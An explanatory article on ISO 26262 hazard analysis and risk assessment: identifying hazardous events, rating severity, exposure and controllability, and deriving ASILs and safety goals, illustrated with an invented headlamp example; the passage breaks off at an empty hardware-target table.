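# Hazard analysis, risk assessment and ASIL determination in ISO 26262

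## What the analysis decides and how hazardous events are identified

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, such as power steering and headlamps. Carmakers and their suppliers use it to decide how much care a system needs during development. They make that decision through a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) near the start of a project. Engineers list the ways a vehicle function could go wrong, pair each with the circumstances in which it could hurt someone, and rate the pairs. The ratings lead either to ordinary quality management or to one of four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A, the least stringent, to D, the most stringent. A dangerous combination that is missing from the list gets no rating, so no safety requirement follows from it.

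### Origin and editions

Functional safety is only one part of vehicle safety. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. ISO 26262 therefore covers an airbag that fires on an empty road because of a software error, but not a sharp dashboard edge that could injure someone.

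ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers systematic failures and random hardware failures. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design or production, such as a programming error that recurs under the same conditions. Random hardware failures occur when parts break or wear out unpredictably. Both ideas predate the standard, which ISO adapted from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems. The first edition, published in 2011, applied to series-production passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The second, published in December 2018, added trucks, buses and motorcycles, and covers all series-production road vehicles except mopeds.

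Van Eikema Hommes (2016) compared six standards in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a report for the US road safety regulator, and described ISO 26262 as the first comprehensive voluntary standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics. Van Eikema Hommes also suggested that standards of this type need a more precise definition of "unreasonable risk", a phrase central to ISO's definition of functional safety.

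ISO is preparing a third edition of *Road vehicles — Functional safety*. On 14 October 2026, national standards bodies began a 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 5 (hardware), and ISO opened a ballot on Part 10 (guidelines). The HARA is in Part 3, titled "Concept phase" in the 2018 edition. An earlier project listing by the German standards body, DIN's *Road vehicles*, gives that part the new title "Product development at the item level". Neither the new title nor any public text of the new Part 3 shows whether the HARA itself will change.

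### From item to hazardous event

The analysis covers an item, which is a system or combination of systems that provides a function at vehicle level. A pair of headlamps with their switch, wiring and control unit could be one item. Malfunctioning behaviour is a failure of the item or behaviour its designers did not intend. A hazard is a potential source of harm to people caused by malfunctioning behaviour.

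The risk from a hazard depends heavily on where the vehicle is at the time, so engineers combine each hazard with an operational situation, a circumstance that can occur during the vehicle's life, such as driving at night on an unlit road. They rate this combination, called a hazardous event, rather than the hazard alone.

Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) criticize the last two terms in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*. In research on automated driving, a "situation" is what one road user perceives, whereas the analysis needs a view from outside. "Event" can mean an instant or a stretch of time, and they read ISO 26262 as meaning a stretch of time. A sister standard, ISO 21448, later defined an event as an occurrence at a point in time (ISO, 2022). When filling in the table, it helps to describe both the moment of the fault and how the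 danger unfolds over the following seconds.

ISO 21448 covers hazards outside the scope of the HARA, because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses only departures from it. Suppose a car dips its high beam whenever a camera detects someone coming the other way. If a fault in the control unit keeps the high beam on and dazzles a cyclist, that hazard belongs in the HARA. If every part works to specification but the camera cannot detect the cyclist's weak lamp, the function is inadequate but has not malfunctioned, and the same hazard falls under ISO 21448. ISO lists failures to perceive the surroundings and unexpected behaviour from decision-making algorithms among the causes, and says these matter particularly in systems that use machine learning. It acknowledges that such shortcomings could be called systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need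 different remedies. ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks on a vehicle's security.

### The identification step by step

The work begins with a written definition of the item. Knopf's (2019) master's thesis at Colorado State University, *Comprehensive Concept-Phase System Safety Analysis for Hybrid-Electric Vehicles Utilizing Automated Driving Functions*, says this definition covers the item's functions and how it depends on and interacts with the driver, the environment and other items. From here on, headlamps serve as an invented example. Their main function is to light the road ahead whenever the driver requests it.

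Next, the analysts ignore the item's own safety mechanisms, a rule that Schranner, Abassi Misheni and Warnecke (2020), in *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development*, take from the 2018 edition. The HARA has to establish how great the risk is without these mechanisms, so that engineers know how good the mechanisms must be. Suppose the headlamps have a backup circuit that keeps one lamp lit when the main circuit fails. An analyst who counted on the backup would conclude that total darkness hardly ever happens and that the headlamps need no special care. The project would then have no reason to build the backup carefully, even though the analyst's conclusion depends on it working.

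The third step is to search for malfunctions, usually with a set of guide words borrowed from a technique called the hazard and operability study (HazOP). The analyst applies each guide word to each function. Some pairings make no sense, and Knopf's HazOP template includes a chart for marking the ones that make sense. Five common guide words give the following malfunctions for the headlamps.

| Guide word | Malfunction | Hazard at vehicle level |
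|---|---|---|
| No | Both lamps go out while the car is moving | Sudden loss of light on the road |
| Too little | Both lamps dim to a fraction of their brightness | Reduced light on the road |
| Too much | The low beam shines far brighter than its design allows | Glare for other road users |
| Unintended | The high beam comes on without a command | Glare for other road users |
| Too late | The lamps light several seconds after the driver enters a tunnel | Temporary lack of light on the road |

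The right-hand column shows the fourth step, which is to state the hazard in terms of what the whole vehicle does. A corroded connector, a blown fuse and a software crash can each put out both lamps, and the effect on the driver is the same. Working at this level keeps the list short, since two of the five malfunctions above lead to the same hazard. It also lets a team do the analysis before choosing components such as the fuse.

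Finally, the analysts combine hazards with operational situations. Schranner and colleagues quote the standard, which requires analysts to describe the situations and operating modes in which malfunctioning behaviour "will result in a hazardous event". These include foreseeable misuse, and the standard's own example is a driver who follows the car in front too closely. Schranner and colleagues also break the hazardous event into a source (the item), a mechanism (the malfunction in a given situation) and a target (the people it may hurt). Headlamps that fail in a locked, empty garage don't cause a hazardous event, because nobody is there to be hurt.

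Take the first row of the table, sudden failure of both headlamps, in three situations:

- (a) At night on an unlit winding road, the driver loses sight of the next bend and may leave the road or cross into oncoming traffic.
- (b) At night on a lit city street, the driver can still see by the street lamps, though a pedestrian may fail to notice a dark car.
- (c) In daylight, the driver may not notice anything at all.

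The different hazardous events share the same malfunction and hazard, but each one gets its own ratings for severity, exposure and controllability.

### Two analyses in practice

Carmakers seldom publish these analyses, so the open literature is thin. Knopf's thesis came out of two student projects that converted production vehicles, a Chevrolet Blazer and a Toyota Tacoma, into hybrids with some automated driving functions. It applied five techniques across 11 vehicle systems:

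- a preliminary hazard analysis, which looks broadly for hazards and countermeasures early in the design;
- a design failure mode and effects analysis, which works upwards from the failure of a part and ranks each risk by multiplying scores for severity, occurrence and detection;
- a system element fault analysis, which traces the effect of component faults through an architecture that the team has already chosen;
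- a HazOP;
- a system theoretic process analysis, which treats failures as control problems and uses phrases such as a function "provided but incorrect timing".

The analysis produced 116 safety goals, which are top-level safety requirements, and 950 functional requirements beneath them. Knopf departed from ISO 26262 in two ways that affect how to read these figures. The analysis counted loss of property and of the system itself as well as injury, and it omitted ASIL ratings after safety engineers at General Motors and the supplier Continental advised that they were too subjective. The thesis is therefore good evidence about finding hazards, but not about rating them.

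Using several techniques helps because each finds requirements the others miss. According to Knopf, process analysis finds control problems that other methods do not, but does not easily detect faults in single components. Knopf sorts techniques into three kinds. Inductive techniques reason from a cause, such as a flat tyre, to its effects. Deductive techniques start from a known effect and look for its causes. Exploratory techniques start from a deviation in the middle and look for both causes and effects. Three of the five chosen techniques are inductive and two are exploratory, so none is deductive, although Knopf says deductive techniques more easily find hazards caused by several interacting failures. The total of 950 requirements reflects a lot of work but is little evidence of what the search missed.

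Stolte and colleagues published a complete HARA table, which is rarer. It covers a vehicle that protects roadworks on German motorways. The vehicle drives itself along the hard shoulder behind a leading work vehicle, without human supervision and at no more than 12 km/h. In Follow Mode it keeps about 90 m back. In Coupled Mode it closes to about 10 m to get past the lanes where traffic joins and leaves the motorway. It also has a standstill mode and a manual mode with an ordinary driver. The item included only the control logic, and the brakes, steering, drivetrain and sensors were connected elements outside it.

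Experts from the project's industrial partners carried out the analysis in repeated group meetings. Their table has 59 rows, 14 of them marked "No Hazard", and leads to 17 safety goals. The "No Hazard" rows record which cases the experts considered and why they dismissed them. In one, a display shows the wrong operating mode while a human is driving, which would only confuse the trained crew for a moment. In Follow Mode, however, the same error may lead the crew to believe that the vehicle is standing still or closely coupled when it is about to follow them into a joining lane, from which it could drift into motorway traffic. The table lists this event twice, once for a convoy of trucks, in which the first truck hides the slow vehicle from the second, and once for cars with a clear view.

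They also revised the table in two ways. Sometimes they changed the item. For example, they dropped an early plan to let the vehicle pull out into the right-hand lane to get round obstacles, because they judged it too difficult for the project's resources. At other times they left the item's functions alone and defined the hazardous events more precisely, for example by separating unintended steering within the permitted angle from steering beyond it.

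### How complete the list can be

A team that follows the method can show that it considered every combination of the functions, guide words and situations it listed, and a reviewer can check this row by row. The analysis can still miss hazardous events, because people compile those lists and may leave things out. Stolte and colleagues extracted their functions by hand from a prose description, and needed several rounds because the description omitted some functions and defined others in contradictory ways. They added a safety goal on keeping the anti-lock brakes working only in a later round, although they already had a closely related goal. The vehicle was slow and had a narrow job, yet the contributors, who had between one and more than ten years of experience, agreed that it was hard to take everything relevant into account. Stolte and colleagues warn that expert knowledge alone may miss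 scenarios and so lead to unsafe systems. They had no second team's list to compare with theirs, so the number of events they missed is unknown.

Ten functions, five guide words and twenty situations make 1,000 combinations, and splitting every situation into wet and dry roads makes 2,000. Some members of the same project proposed a method that generates such a list automatically, but a person must still judge whether each entry is dangerous. A computer also cannot add a situation that nobody thought to describe, and this problem is greater for driverless vehicles in open traffic.

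Stolte and colleagues cite a more modest test, proposed by Johansson, for when a team can reasonably stop. Experts challenge each hazardous event in turn, and if they find no further events that would lead to new safety goals, the list is probably complete. This is a sensible target because a missing event does no harm if another event already produces the same requirement at the same ASIL. However, the test can miss events that would raise the ASIL of an existing safety goal. If a team listed the headlamp failure only for the lit street and for daylight, it would already have the right safety goal, to prevent sudden loss of both lamps, and adding the unlit winding road would not produce a new one. The list would pass Johansson's test even though its ratings were based only on the two situations in which the driver can still see. Stolte and colleagues therefore also compared the ratings of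 events that shared a safety goal.

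## How severity, exposure and controllability are rated

A malfunction does not always cause an accident, because people may not be exposed to the hazard when it arises, or may be able to control the outcome if they are, according to the guidelines in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018). The exposure and controllability scales rate these two possibilities, and the severity scale rates the injuries if neither prevents harm. A higher number is worse on all three scales. If analysts have reasonable doubt between two classes, they must choose the higher one, a rule that Schranner and colleagues quote from the 2018 edition.

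Most of the numerical thresholds below come from Annex B of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018). The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance and is not binding.

### Severity

Severity is the estimated extent of injury to anyone the event may hurt, including passengers, people in other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Annex B relates the severity classes to the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which crash researchers use to rank injuries by how much they threaten life. AIS 0 means no injury. AIS 1 covers light injuries such as whiplash, and AIS 2 covers moderate ones such as a simple fracture. AIS 3 injuries are severe but do not threaten life. At AIS 4 the victim will probably survive, at AIS 5 survival is uncertain, and AIS 6 injuries are extremely critical or fatal.

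| Class | Meaning | Threshold in Annex B | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | No injuries | Less than 10% chance of AIS 1 or worse | Scraping a post while parking |
| S1 | Light and moderate injuries | More than 10% chance of AIS 1 or worse | Sliding sideways into a tree at very low speed |
| S2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | More than 10% chance of AIS 3 or worse | The same impact at low speed |
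| S3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | More than 10% chance of AIS 5 or worse | The same impact at medium speed |

An event belongs in the highest severity class whose threshold it passes. Suppose that out of 100 crashes of one kind, 60 injure someone, 15 cause an injury of AIS 3 or worse, and 4 cause an injury of AIS 5 or worse. The event is S2 because 15% is above the threshold and 4% is below it, but some crashes in an S2 event can still be fatal.

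To use these thresholds, a team needs to know how likely each injury is in a given crash. SAE International's recommended practice J2980, *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), helps with this. *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) describes the J2980 severity table, which assigns a class based on collision type and speed. Both matter because a car has less structure to absorb a blow from the side than from the front, so a side impact can injure people at a lower speed.

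The practice, first issued in 2015, covers only collisions and only systems that control the vehicle's motion. SAE International chose these systems because their hazards generally receive higher ASILs. The practice does not cover, for example, an electrical fault that starts a battery fire. Khastgir and colleagues found the 2015 edition's two parameters too few and listed others, such as the vehicle's mass, the type of obstacle and the slope of the road.

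In one severity table, drawn up specifically for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h, hitting a nearly stationary pedestrian is rated S0 below 11 km/h, S1 from 11 to 16 km/h and S2 above 16 km/h. Each rating is one class higher if the pedestrian is walking at up to 6 km/h. Because the boundaries are so close together, a team has to state the speeds it assumed so that others can check the rating.

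### Exposure

Exposure is the likelihood of being in a situation that would be hazardous if the failure happened at the same time. Annex B has two ways to measure it: the share of the vehicle's operating time spent in the situation, and how often the situation occurs.

| Class | Share of operating time | Frequency | Example, rated by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 (incredible) | No threshold | No threshold | An aircraft lands on the road ahead |
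| E1 (very low) | Not specified | Less than once a year for the great majority of drivers | Jump-starting the car |
| E2 (low) | Less than 1% | A few times a year for the great majority of drivers | Driving on snow, in a region with mild winters |
| E3 (medium) | 1% to 10% | Once a month or more for an average driver | Refuelling |
| E4 (high) | More than 10% | On almost every drive | Braking |

Exposure can be measured by operating time or by frequency, depending on when the fault causes harm. The consultancy Kugler Maag recommends operating time for faults with an immediate effect, such as lights going out during a night drive. This fault is dangerous if it occurs while the car is on a dark road, so the risk grows with the time spent there. For a fault that stays hidden until a certain situation arises, Kugler Maag recommends frequency. An airbag may have failed months before a collision,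 so the risk depends on how often collisions happen.

Rating exposure by duration instead of frequency can change the result by two classes. A driver who reverses for 15 seconds in every half-hour trip spends about 0.8% of operating time in reverse, which is E2, but does it on almost every drive, which is E4. E2 is appropriate if the fault is a sudden surge of power, and E4 if it is a parking sensor that failed unnoticed a week earlier. Duration can also give the higher class. Two five-hour mountain crossings a year make up 3.3% of 300 hours of driving, which is E3 by duration, but they happen only a few times a year, which is E2 by frequency.

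Neither measure includes the probability of the fault itself. Analysts assume that the fault occurs and ask what the vehicle is likely to be doing at that moment. The ASIL determines how much care goes into making the fault rare, so analysts cannot assume that care when they rate the hazard. They ignore the item's safety mechanisms for the same reason. The fault's probability would also be hard to estimate, because the team may not have chosen any components at this stage and systematic failures such as software errors are difficult to quantify in any case, as Monkhouse (2022) points out in *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York. For similar reasons, analysts ignore how many vehicles carry the item, so a rare optional extra gets the same exposure class as standard equipment.

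Teams can look up exposure classes instead of estimating every share of driving time themselves. The German industry association, the Verband der Automobilindustrie (VDA), has used statistics to compile a catalogue of situations with an exposure class for each. Schranner and colleagues used it to analyse a drivetrain fault that suddenly delivers full engine torque. Driving straight ahead on a road with normal grip is E4 in the catalogue, and driving on a road with low friction is E3. Their low-friction case covered only a right-angled turn on a city street at about 12 km/h, but they kept E3, which is cautious because such turns take up less time than driving on slippery roads as a whole.

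According to *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (2014), the example tables in Annex B may lead to exposure values that are too high. An entry for one condition, such as a wet road, overstates the exposure if the danger also requires darkness and a sharp bend. Multiplying the shares of time for the separate conditions can make the exposure too low. If drivers spend 5% of their time in freezing weather and 2% on snow, the product is 0.1%, or E2. But snow mostly lies in freezing weather, so the two conditions coincide for nearly 2% of the time, which is E3.

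All these estimates treat exposure as a fact about roads and drivers. Schranner and colleagues say it does not depend on the technical design, because every variant of an item meets the same situations. Johansson and Sanfridson argue that automated driving systems are different, since their own decisions can reduce risk. For example, a vehicle that avoids driving in fog lowers its exposure to fog. The exposure rating then depends partly on how the system under analysis behaves, and a fault in that behaviour could make the rating wrong.

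### Splitting a situation into smaller ones

Suppose drivers spend 12% of their operating time on unlit roads at night. For a headlamp failure, this situation is rated E4. A team then divides it into straight and winding roads, each either wet or dry, and finds that each of the four combinations takes up 3% of operating time. Each is now rated E3, and no E4 rating remains, although drivers spend as much time on unlit roads as before. Dividing the 12% into 13 equal parts would bring each below 1%, which is E2. A lower exposure class usually lowers the ASIL too, so a team could reduce its obligations just by describing driving situations in more detail.

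ISO 26262 requires analysts to ensure that the level of detail in their list of situations does not inappropriately lower the ASIL. They can do so by grouping similar situations back together.

Detail still helps analysts judge severity and controllability. In a 2020 study of a motorway driving system, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, accepts that analysts may need to vary how finely they describe situations when they assess exposure. Deciding which situations count as similar is the difficult part. If all four kinds of unlit road have the same severity and controllability, the team should merge them and return the exposure rating to E4.

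If the situations have different ratings, one safe method is to add up the driving time of all those at least as bad as a given level. Suppose the winding roads are rated C3 and the straight ones C2, with equal severity. The winding roads make up 6% of driving time, which gives E3 with C3. All four situations make up 12%, which gives E4 with a controllability rating of at least C2. The team should determine the ASIL for each combination and keep the higher one.

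### Controllability

Monkhouse traces this scale to the European DRIVE projects of the early 1990s, which sorted hazards into five levels from a mere nuisance to uncontrollable. A later project, CAST, simulated a set of vehicle hazards and found that the results correlated with ratings that people had made beforehand at a desk. ISO 26262 has four classes:

- C0, controllable in general. The radio suddenly gets louder.
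- C1, simply controllable. At least 99% of drivers or other people in traffic can usually avoid harm. The steering column stays locked when the driver starts the car, and the driver brakes.
- C2, normally controllable. At least 90% can usually avoid harm. The headlamps go out on an unlit country road, and the driver manages to stop in lane.
- C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable. Fewer than 90% can usually avoid harm. The brakes fail completely.

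Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, says analysts should assume an average driver in suitable condition with standard training. In practice, domain experts often choose the class from their knowledge of the function and their experience of vehicle handling. Monkhouse concedes that this may seem unscientific but considers it workable in an industry that has changed its products slowly and kept much the same controls for a century.

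Engineers can also turn controllability into limits that a safety mechanism can monitor. In one of Monkhouse's examples, a car's acceleration must not exceed the driver's demand by more than 1.5 m/s² for longer than one second. In another, electric motors in the wheels can pull a car sideways if one delivers more power than the other. Studies of how drivers respond led to a limit of 30 kW per tonne on the difference in power.

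### What a test with drivers can prove

A more direct way to support a rating is to trigger the fault on a test track or in a simulator and count how many drivers cope. Suppose a fraction *p* of all drivers can control the event, and the testers choose *n* drivers at random. The probability that all of them succeed is *pⁿ*. If no driver fails, the testers can conclude with 95% confidence that the true fraction is above *p* only if *n* is large enough that *pⁿ* is 0.05 or less.

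If 85% of drivers could control the situation, the probability that all 20 drivers in a test would succeed is 0.85²⁰, or about 0.04, so 20 successes out of 20 support a claim of 85%. They do not support the 90% that C2 requires, because 0.90²⁰ is about 0.12. Stronger claims require many more drivers, and a single failure raises the number further.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Drivers needed with no failures | Drivers needed with one failure |
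|---|---|---|
| At least 85% can control the event | 19 | 30 |
| At least 90% (C2) | 29 | 46 |
| At least 99% (C1) | 299 | 473 |

Tests nevertheless usually use 20 drivers, a number that comes from an earlier code of practice for driver assistance systems. EUCAR's *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022) attributes that code to the three European RESPONSE projects, which ran from 1998 to 2008. Annex B adopts the code's test and accepts 20 successes out of 20 as adequate evidence for C2, although it states that this result demonstrates only 85% controllability.

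A fault that 89% of drivers can control belongs in C3, yet it has about a one in ten chance of passing a C2 test in which all 20 drivers must keep control. C1 has a higher threshold, at least 99% of drivers, and according to Annex B a test at that level may not be feasible because it would need too many people. Teams therefore have to support a C1 rating mainly with expert judgement and other indirect evidence.

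### When the driver shares control or is absent

Monkhouse identifies three assumptions behind the scale: the driver is always responsible for the vehicle, the driver is part of the control loop and so stays aware of the surroundings, and a system that detects a fault in itself can safely switch off. Even modest automation weakens these assumptions. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, leaves the driver to watch the system and to brake if it cannot brake hard enough. Monkhouse draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on industrial automation to note that people are worse at monitoring a task than at doing it.

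Controllability is even harder to rate for lane-keeping assistance, which intervenes when a car drifts out of its lane, often because the driver is distracted. If the system fails at that moment, the driver has to take over when least likely to be ready. Lane-keeping assistance may also undermine older ratings, such as the one for a loss of power steering, which assumed that the driver was already steering. Monkhouse concludes that controllability needs a more precise definition and that the risk model needs to be re-evaluated. The thesis offers a method for finding hazards caused by shared control, with case studies as a proof of concept, but it does not propose a new set of classes.

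SAE International grades driving automation from level 0, with none, to level 5, where the system can drive everywhere. At level 3 the system drives but may prompt a person to take over. Schildbach expects the controllability rating to be C3 generally from level 3 upwards, since the occupant may be unable to control the vehicle at all. This cautious choice fits the rule on doubtful cases, but the controllability rating then no longer separates mild faults from serious ones, and only severity and exposure can do so.

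A hazardous event involving a driverless vehicle can still be rated below C3, because ISO's definition of controllability also counts the reactions of other people at risk. If a driverless shuttle brakes for no reason, the driver behind may be able to stop in time. A pedestrian may be able to step out of the way of a vehicle that creeps forward at walking pace. To claim C2, a team would have to show that at least 90% of the people in that position can usually avoid harm, which is difficult when they include children and people with limited mobility.

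Khastgir and colleagues' controllability table for a driverless pod uses the pod's speed and emergency braking, the distance to the obstacle and the time left before a collision. A pod at 11 to 16 km/h that can brake hard, with more than 6 m and two seconds to spare, is rated C0. The table measures the pod's ability to stop rather than people's ability to avoid harm, which is what ISO's scale measures. If the brakes are part of the item, the rating also counts the item's own ability to prevent the accident, which analysts are supposed to ignore.

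*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a way to give such credit openly. Analysts would record two further properties alongside controllability, each on a four-step scale. Three of the six authors work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company owned by Daimler Truck.

Transferability is the vehicle's ability to hand control to a fallback system and reach a safe state in the time available after a fault. T0 means a seamless switch to a fully redundant system, T1 a reliable fallback with reduced abilities, T2 a partial or uncertain fallback, and T3 that no fallback is defined or achievable. The class depends on the lower confidence bound of the success rate, so these tests have the same statistical limits as driver tests. Shinde and colleagues also compare the class claimed for the design with the class supported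 by evidence in a particular scene. For example, a truck designed to pull onto the hard shoulder may have to stop in its lane where roadworks block the shoulder. If the class supported there is one worse than the class claimed, the developer has to qualify the claim, test further or restrict where the truck operates.

Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate the vehicle's movements before they must commit to their own. It is classed from P0 to P3 according to the worst of four measurements: how normal the motion is for the setting, how clearly it shows what the vehicle will do next, whether the signals match the motion, and how often the vehicle jerks or brakes without a visible reason. A pedestrian at a crossing, for example, must be able to tell what the vehicle will do early enough to react.

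To combine the two scales, Shinde and colleagues start from the transferability number, add one for P2 or two for P3, and cap the result at three, so T1 with P2 gives C2. They call this rule illustrative and discuss an alternative that takes the higher of the T and P numbers. Switching to the alternative would raise T0 with P2 from C1 to C2 and lower T2 with P2 from C3 to C2. Choosing between the rules still requires comparing them with data on hazardous events. The classes are also uncalibrated, and developers would have to set thresholds for each type of vehicle, setting and scenario.

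The proposal keeps the ordinary controllability class and does not relax the ASIL, so a project that adopted it would still have to justify a C rating in the usual way. It also forbids double counting. For example, if a backup steering computer improves the transferability class, the team cannot normally also count that computer as the safety measure that satisfies the resulting ASIL. Shinde and colleagues allow an exception only if the computer's availability is part of the item definition and the team can justify relying on it in that hazardous event.

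## From three ratings to an ASIL and a safety goal

A table in Part 3 of ISO 26262 maps the three ratings of a hazardous event to an ASIL or QM. The table has 36 entries, one for each combination of S1 to S3, E1 to E4 and C1 to C3. Khastgir and colleagues reproduce it in full.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
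| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Schildbach describes a shortcut that gives the same results by adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and 6 or less gives QM. If any of the three classes is zero, the event gets no ASIL, whatever the total. For example, S3, E4 and C0 add up to 7, but the result is QM because people can generally control the event.

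Only one of the 36 combinations leads to ASIL D. Three lead to C, six to B, eight to A and the remaining 18 to QM. These counts don't show how common each result is in practice, because the hazardous events of real vehicles may cluster in any part of the table.

The headlamp example can now be finished. The ratings below, for sudden failure of both lamps, are illustrative:

- (a) On an unlit winding road at night, S3, E3 and C2 add up to 8, which gives ASIL B.
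- (b) On a lit city street at night, S2, E4 and C1 add up to 7, which gives ASIL A.
- (c) In daylight, the failure injures nobody, so S0 gives QM.

A small disagreement about (a) would change its ASIL. A team that chose C3 or E4 would arrive at ASIL C, and one that chose S2, E2 or C1 would arrive at ASIL A. For every event with a total of 7 or more, moving any one rating by one class changes the ASIL.

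### Writing the safety goal

For each hazardous event with an ASIL, the team writes a safety goal. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the standard's rule that goals describe "functional objectives", not technological solutions. A goal for the headlamps should not mention a backup circuit or a second fuse, because engineers choose those later. According to Schildbach, the goal is usually to prevent the malfunction, make its consequences less severe or make it easier for the driver to control.

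Many events lead to nearly the same safety goal, and ISO 26262 allows a team to merge similar goals. The merged goal takes the highest ASIL of the goals it replaces. For both events (a) and (b), the goal is to keep the headlamps working, so they share one goal with ASIL B. A lower level would be enough for the city street, but the same headlamps also have to work on the winding road.

A safety goal can also specify a safe state, which is a way of operating after a fault without unreasonable risk. Cruise control can safely switch off after a fault, but the safe state for headlamps must keep some light on the road, because losing all light is the hazard that the goal has to prevent.

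The time available to reach the safe state is also limited. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, describe the fault-tolerant time interval as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. A safety mechanism has to detect the fault and respond within this interval. The complete entry for the headlamps might read as follows, with an invented time:

- **Safety goal:** The headlamps shall not suddenly stop lighting the road while the driver has them switched on.
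- **ASIL:** B.
- **Safe state:** At least one headlamp stays lit on low beam, and a warning lamp alerts the driver.
- **Fault-tolerant time interval:** 0.5 seconds, in which a car at 80 km/h travels about 11 m.

The backup circuit that analysts had to ignore during the HARA can now help meet the goal. Its requirements inherit ASIL B from the goal. A requirement that serves several goals inherits the highest ASIL among them.

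### What a higher ASIL demands of developers

ISO 26262 lists development methods and grades each one by ASIL. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains the symbols: "++" means highly recommended, "+" means recommended, and "o" means no recommendation for or against. Khastgir and colleagues reproduce the grades for software unit tests from the 2011 edition, including these three:

| Test method | A | B | C | D |
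|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements-based test | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Back-to-back comparison of model and code | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Fault injection test | + | + | + | ++ |

Engineers often design control software as a model before they produce the code. In a back-to-back test, they feed the same inputs to the model and the code and compare the outputs. In a fault injection test, they deliberately cause an error, for instance by corrupting a value in memory, and check whether the software handles it. At the headlamp team's ASIL B, the standard recommends both methods. If the team had rated event (a) C3, the standard would highly recommend the back-to-back test, which Khastgir and colleagues say adds considerable cost.

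The ASIL also affects the design. At ASIL C, the only highly recommended mechanism for handling software errors is graceful degradation, in which a system drops some functions to keep others running. ASIL D adds independent parallel redundancy, according to *An Analysis of ISO 26262*.

According to Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, dropping from ASIL D to C halves the development effort. Decomposition is a legitimate way to lower the ASIL of individual parts. Two ASIL B elements can together meet an ASIL D requirement if they are sufficiently independent and each can meet the original requirement alone.

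### How well the table is calibrated

Krisper objects to adding class numbers at all. The classes form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the distances between them, like finishing places in a race. Adding such numbers has no defined meaning unless the steps between them are equal in some sense.

The addition does make sense if each step multiplies the risk by about ten. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, the framework behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, give a formula for a fault that causes harm at once. In simplified notation, the rate of injuries is

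*r = f × e × u × i*

where *f* is the rate of the fault per hour, *e* is the share of driving time spent in the situation, *u* is the probability that nobody avoids the crash, and *i* is the probability that the crash causes the injury. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. If one class higher means a factor of ten in *e*, *u* or *i*, each extra point in the total means that *f* must be ten times lower to keep the injury rate the same.

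Controllability fits this pattern well. At most 1% of people fail to avoid harm in C1, at most 10% in C2 and possibly all in C3. Exposure fits if a team measures it by operating time, because the upper limits of E2, E3 and E4 are 1%, 10% and 100%. Electronic Design notes that the 2011 edition describes each step on both scales as an order of magnitude.

Exposure measured by frequency fits less well. E3 starts at once a month, or 12 times a year. E4 means almost every drive, which for someone who drives twice a day is about 700 times a year, nearly 60 times the E3 minimum. The step from E2 ("a few times a year") to the E3 minimum is much smaller. Krisper also asks where the border between E2 and E3 lies, since a situation that occurs six times a year could belong to either.

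Severity is the hardest scale to reconcile with a factor of ten. The thresholds for S1, S2 and S3 all use the same 10% probability and differ only in the injury: AIS 1, AIS 3 and AIS 5 respectively. Treating each step as a factor of ten therefore means deciding that the worse injury counts ten times as much. That is a value judgement, and the thresholds give no basis for choosing ten.

Even where the steps are right, each class covers a wide range, so the table can rank two events in the wrong order. Suppose two events would cause equally severe injuries, both S3:

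- Drivers spend 9% of their time in the first situation, and 9% of them would fail to control the fault. This is E3 and C2, which gives ASIL B. The product of *e* and *u* is 0.81%.
- Drivers spend 11% of their time in the second situation, and 1.1% would fail to control the fault. This is E4 and C2, which gives ASIL C. The product is 0.12%.

The first event is almost seven times as likely to end in a crash if the fault is equally common, yet it gets the lower ASIL. Krisper calls this risk inversion and gives an example, first described by Cox, from an American military standard. A leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour loses 52.5 pounds a week but gets a medium risk score, while a leak of ten pounds once a week gets a high one.

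### The hardware targets as a check

Part 5 of ISO 26262 provides another check, because it sets numerical targets for random hardware failures that violate a safety goal. Schildbach lists them as 10 failures per billion hours for ASIL D and 100 for both C and B. The formula above then gives the highest rate of very severe injuries (AIS 5 or worse) that the classes would allow, if every crash caused one:

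| Event | ASIL | Hardware target per hour | Highest injury rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
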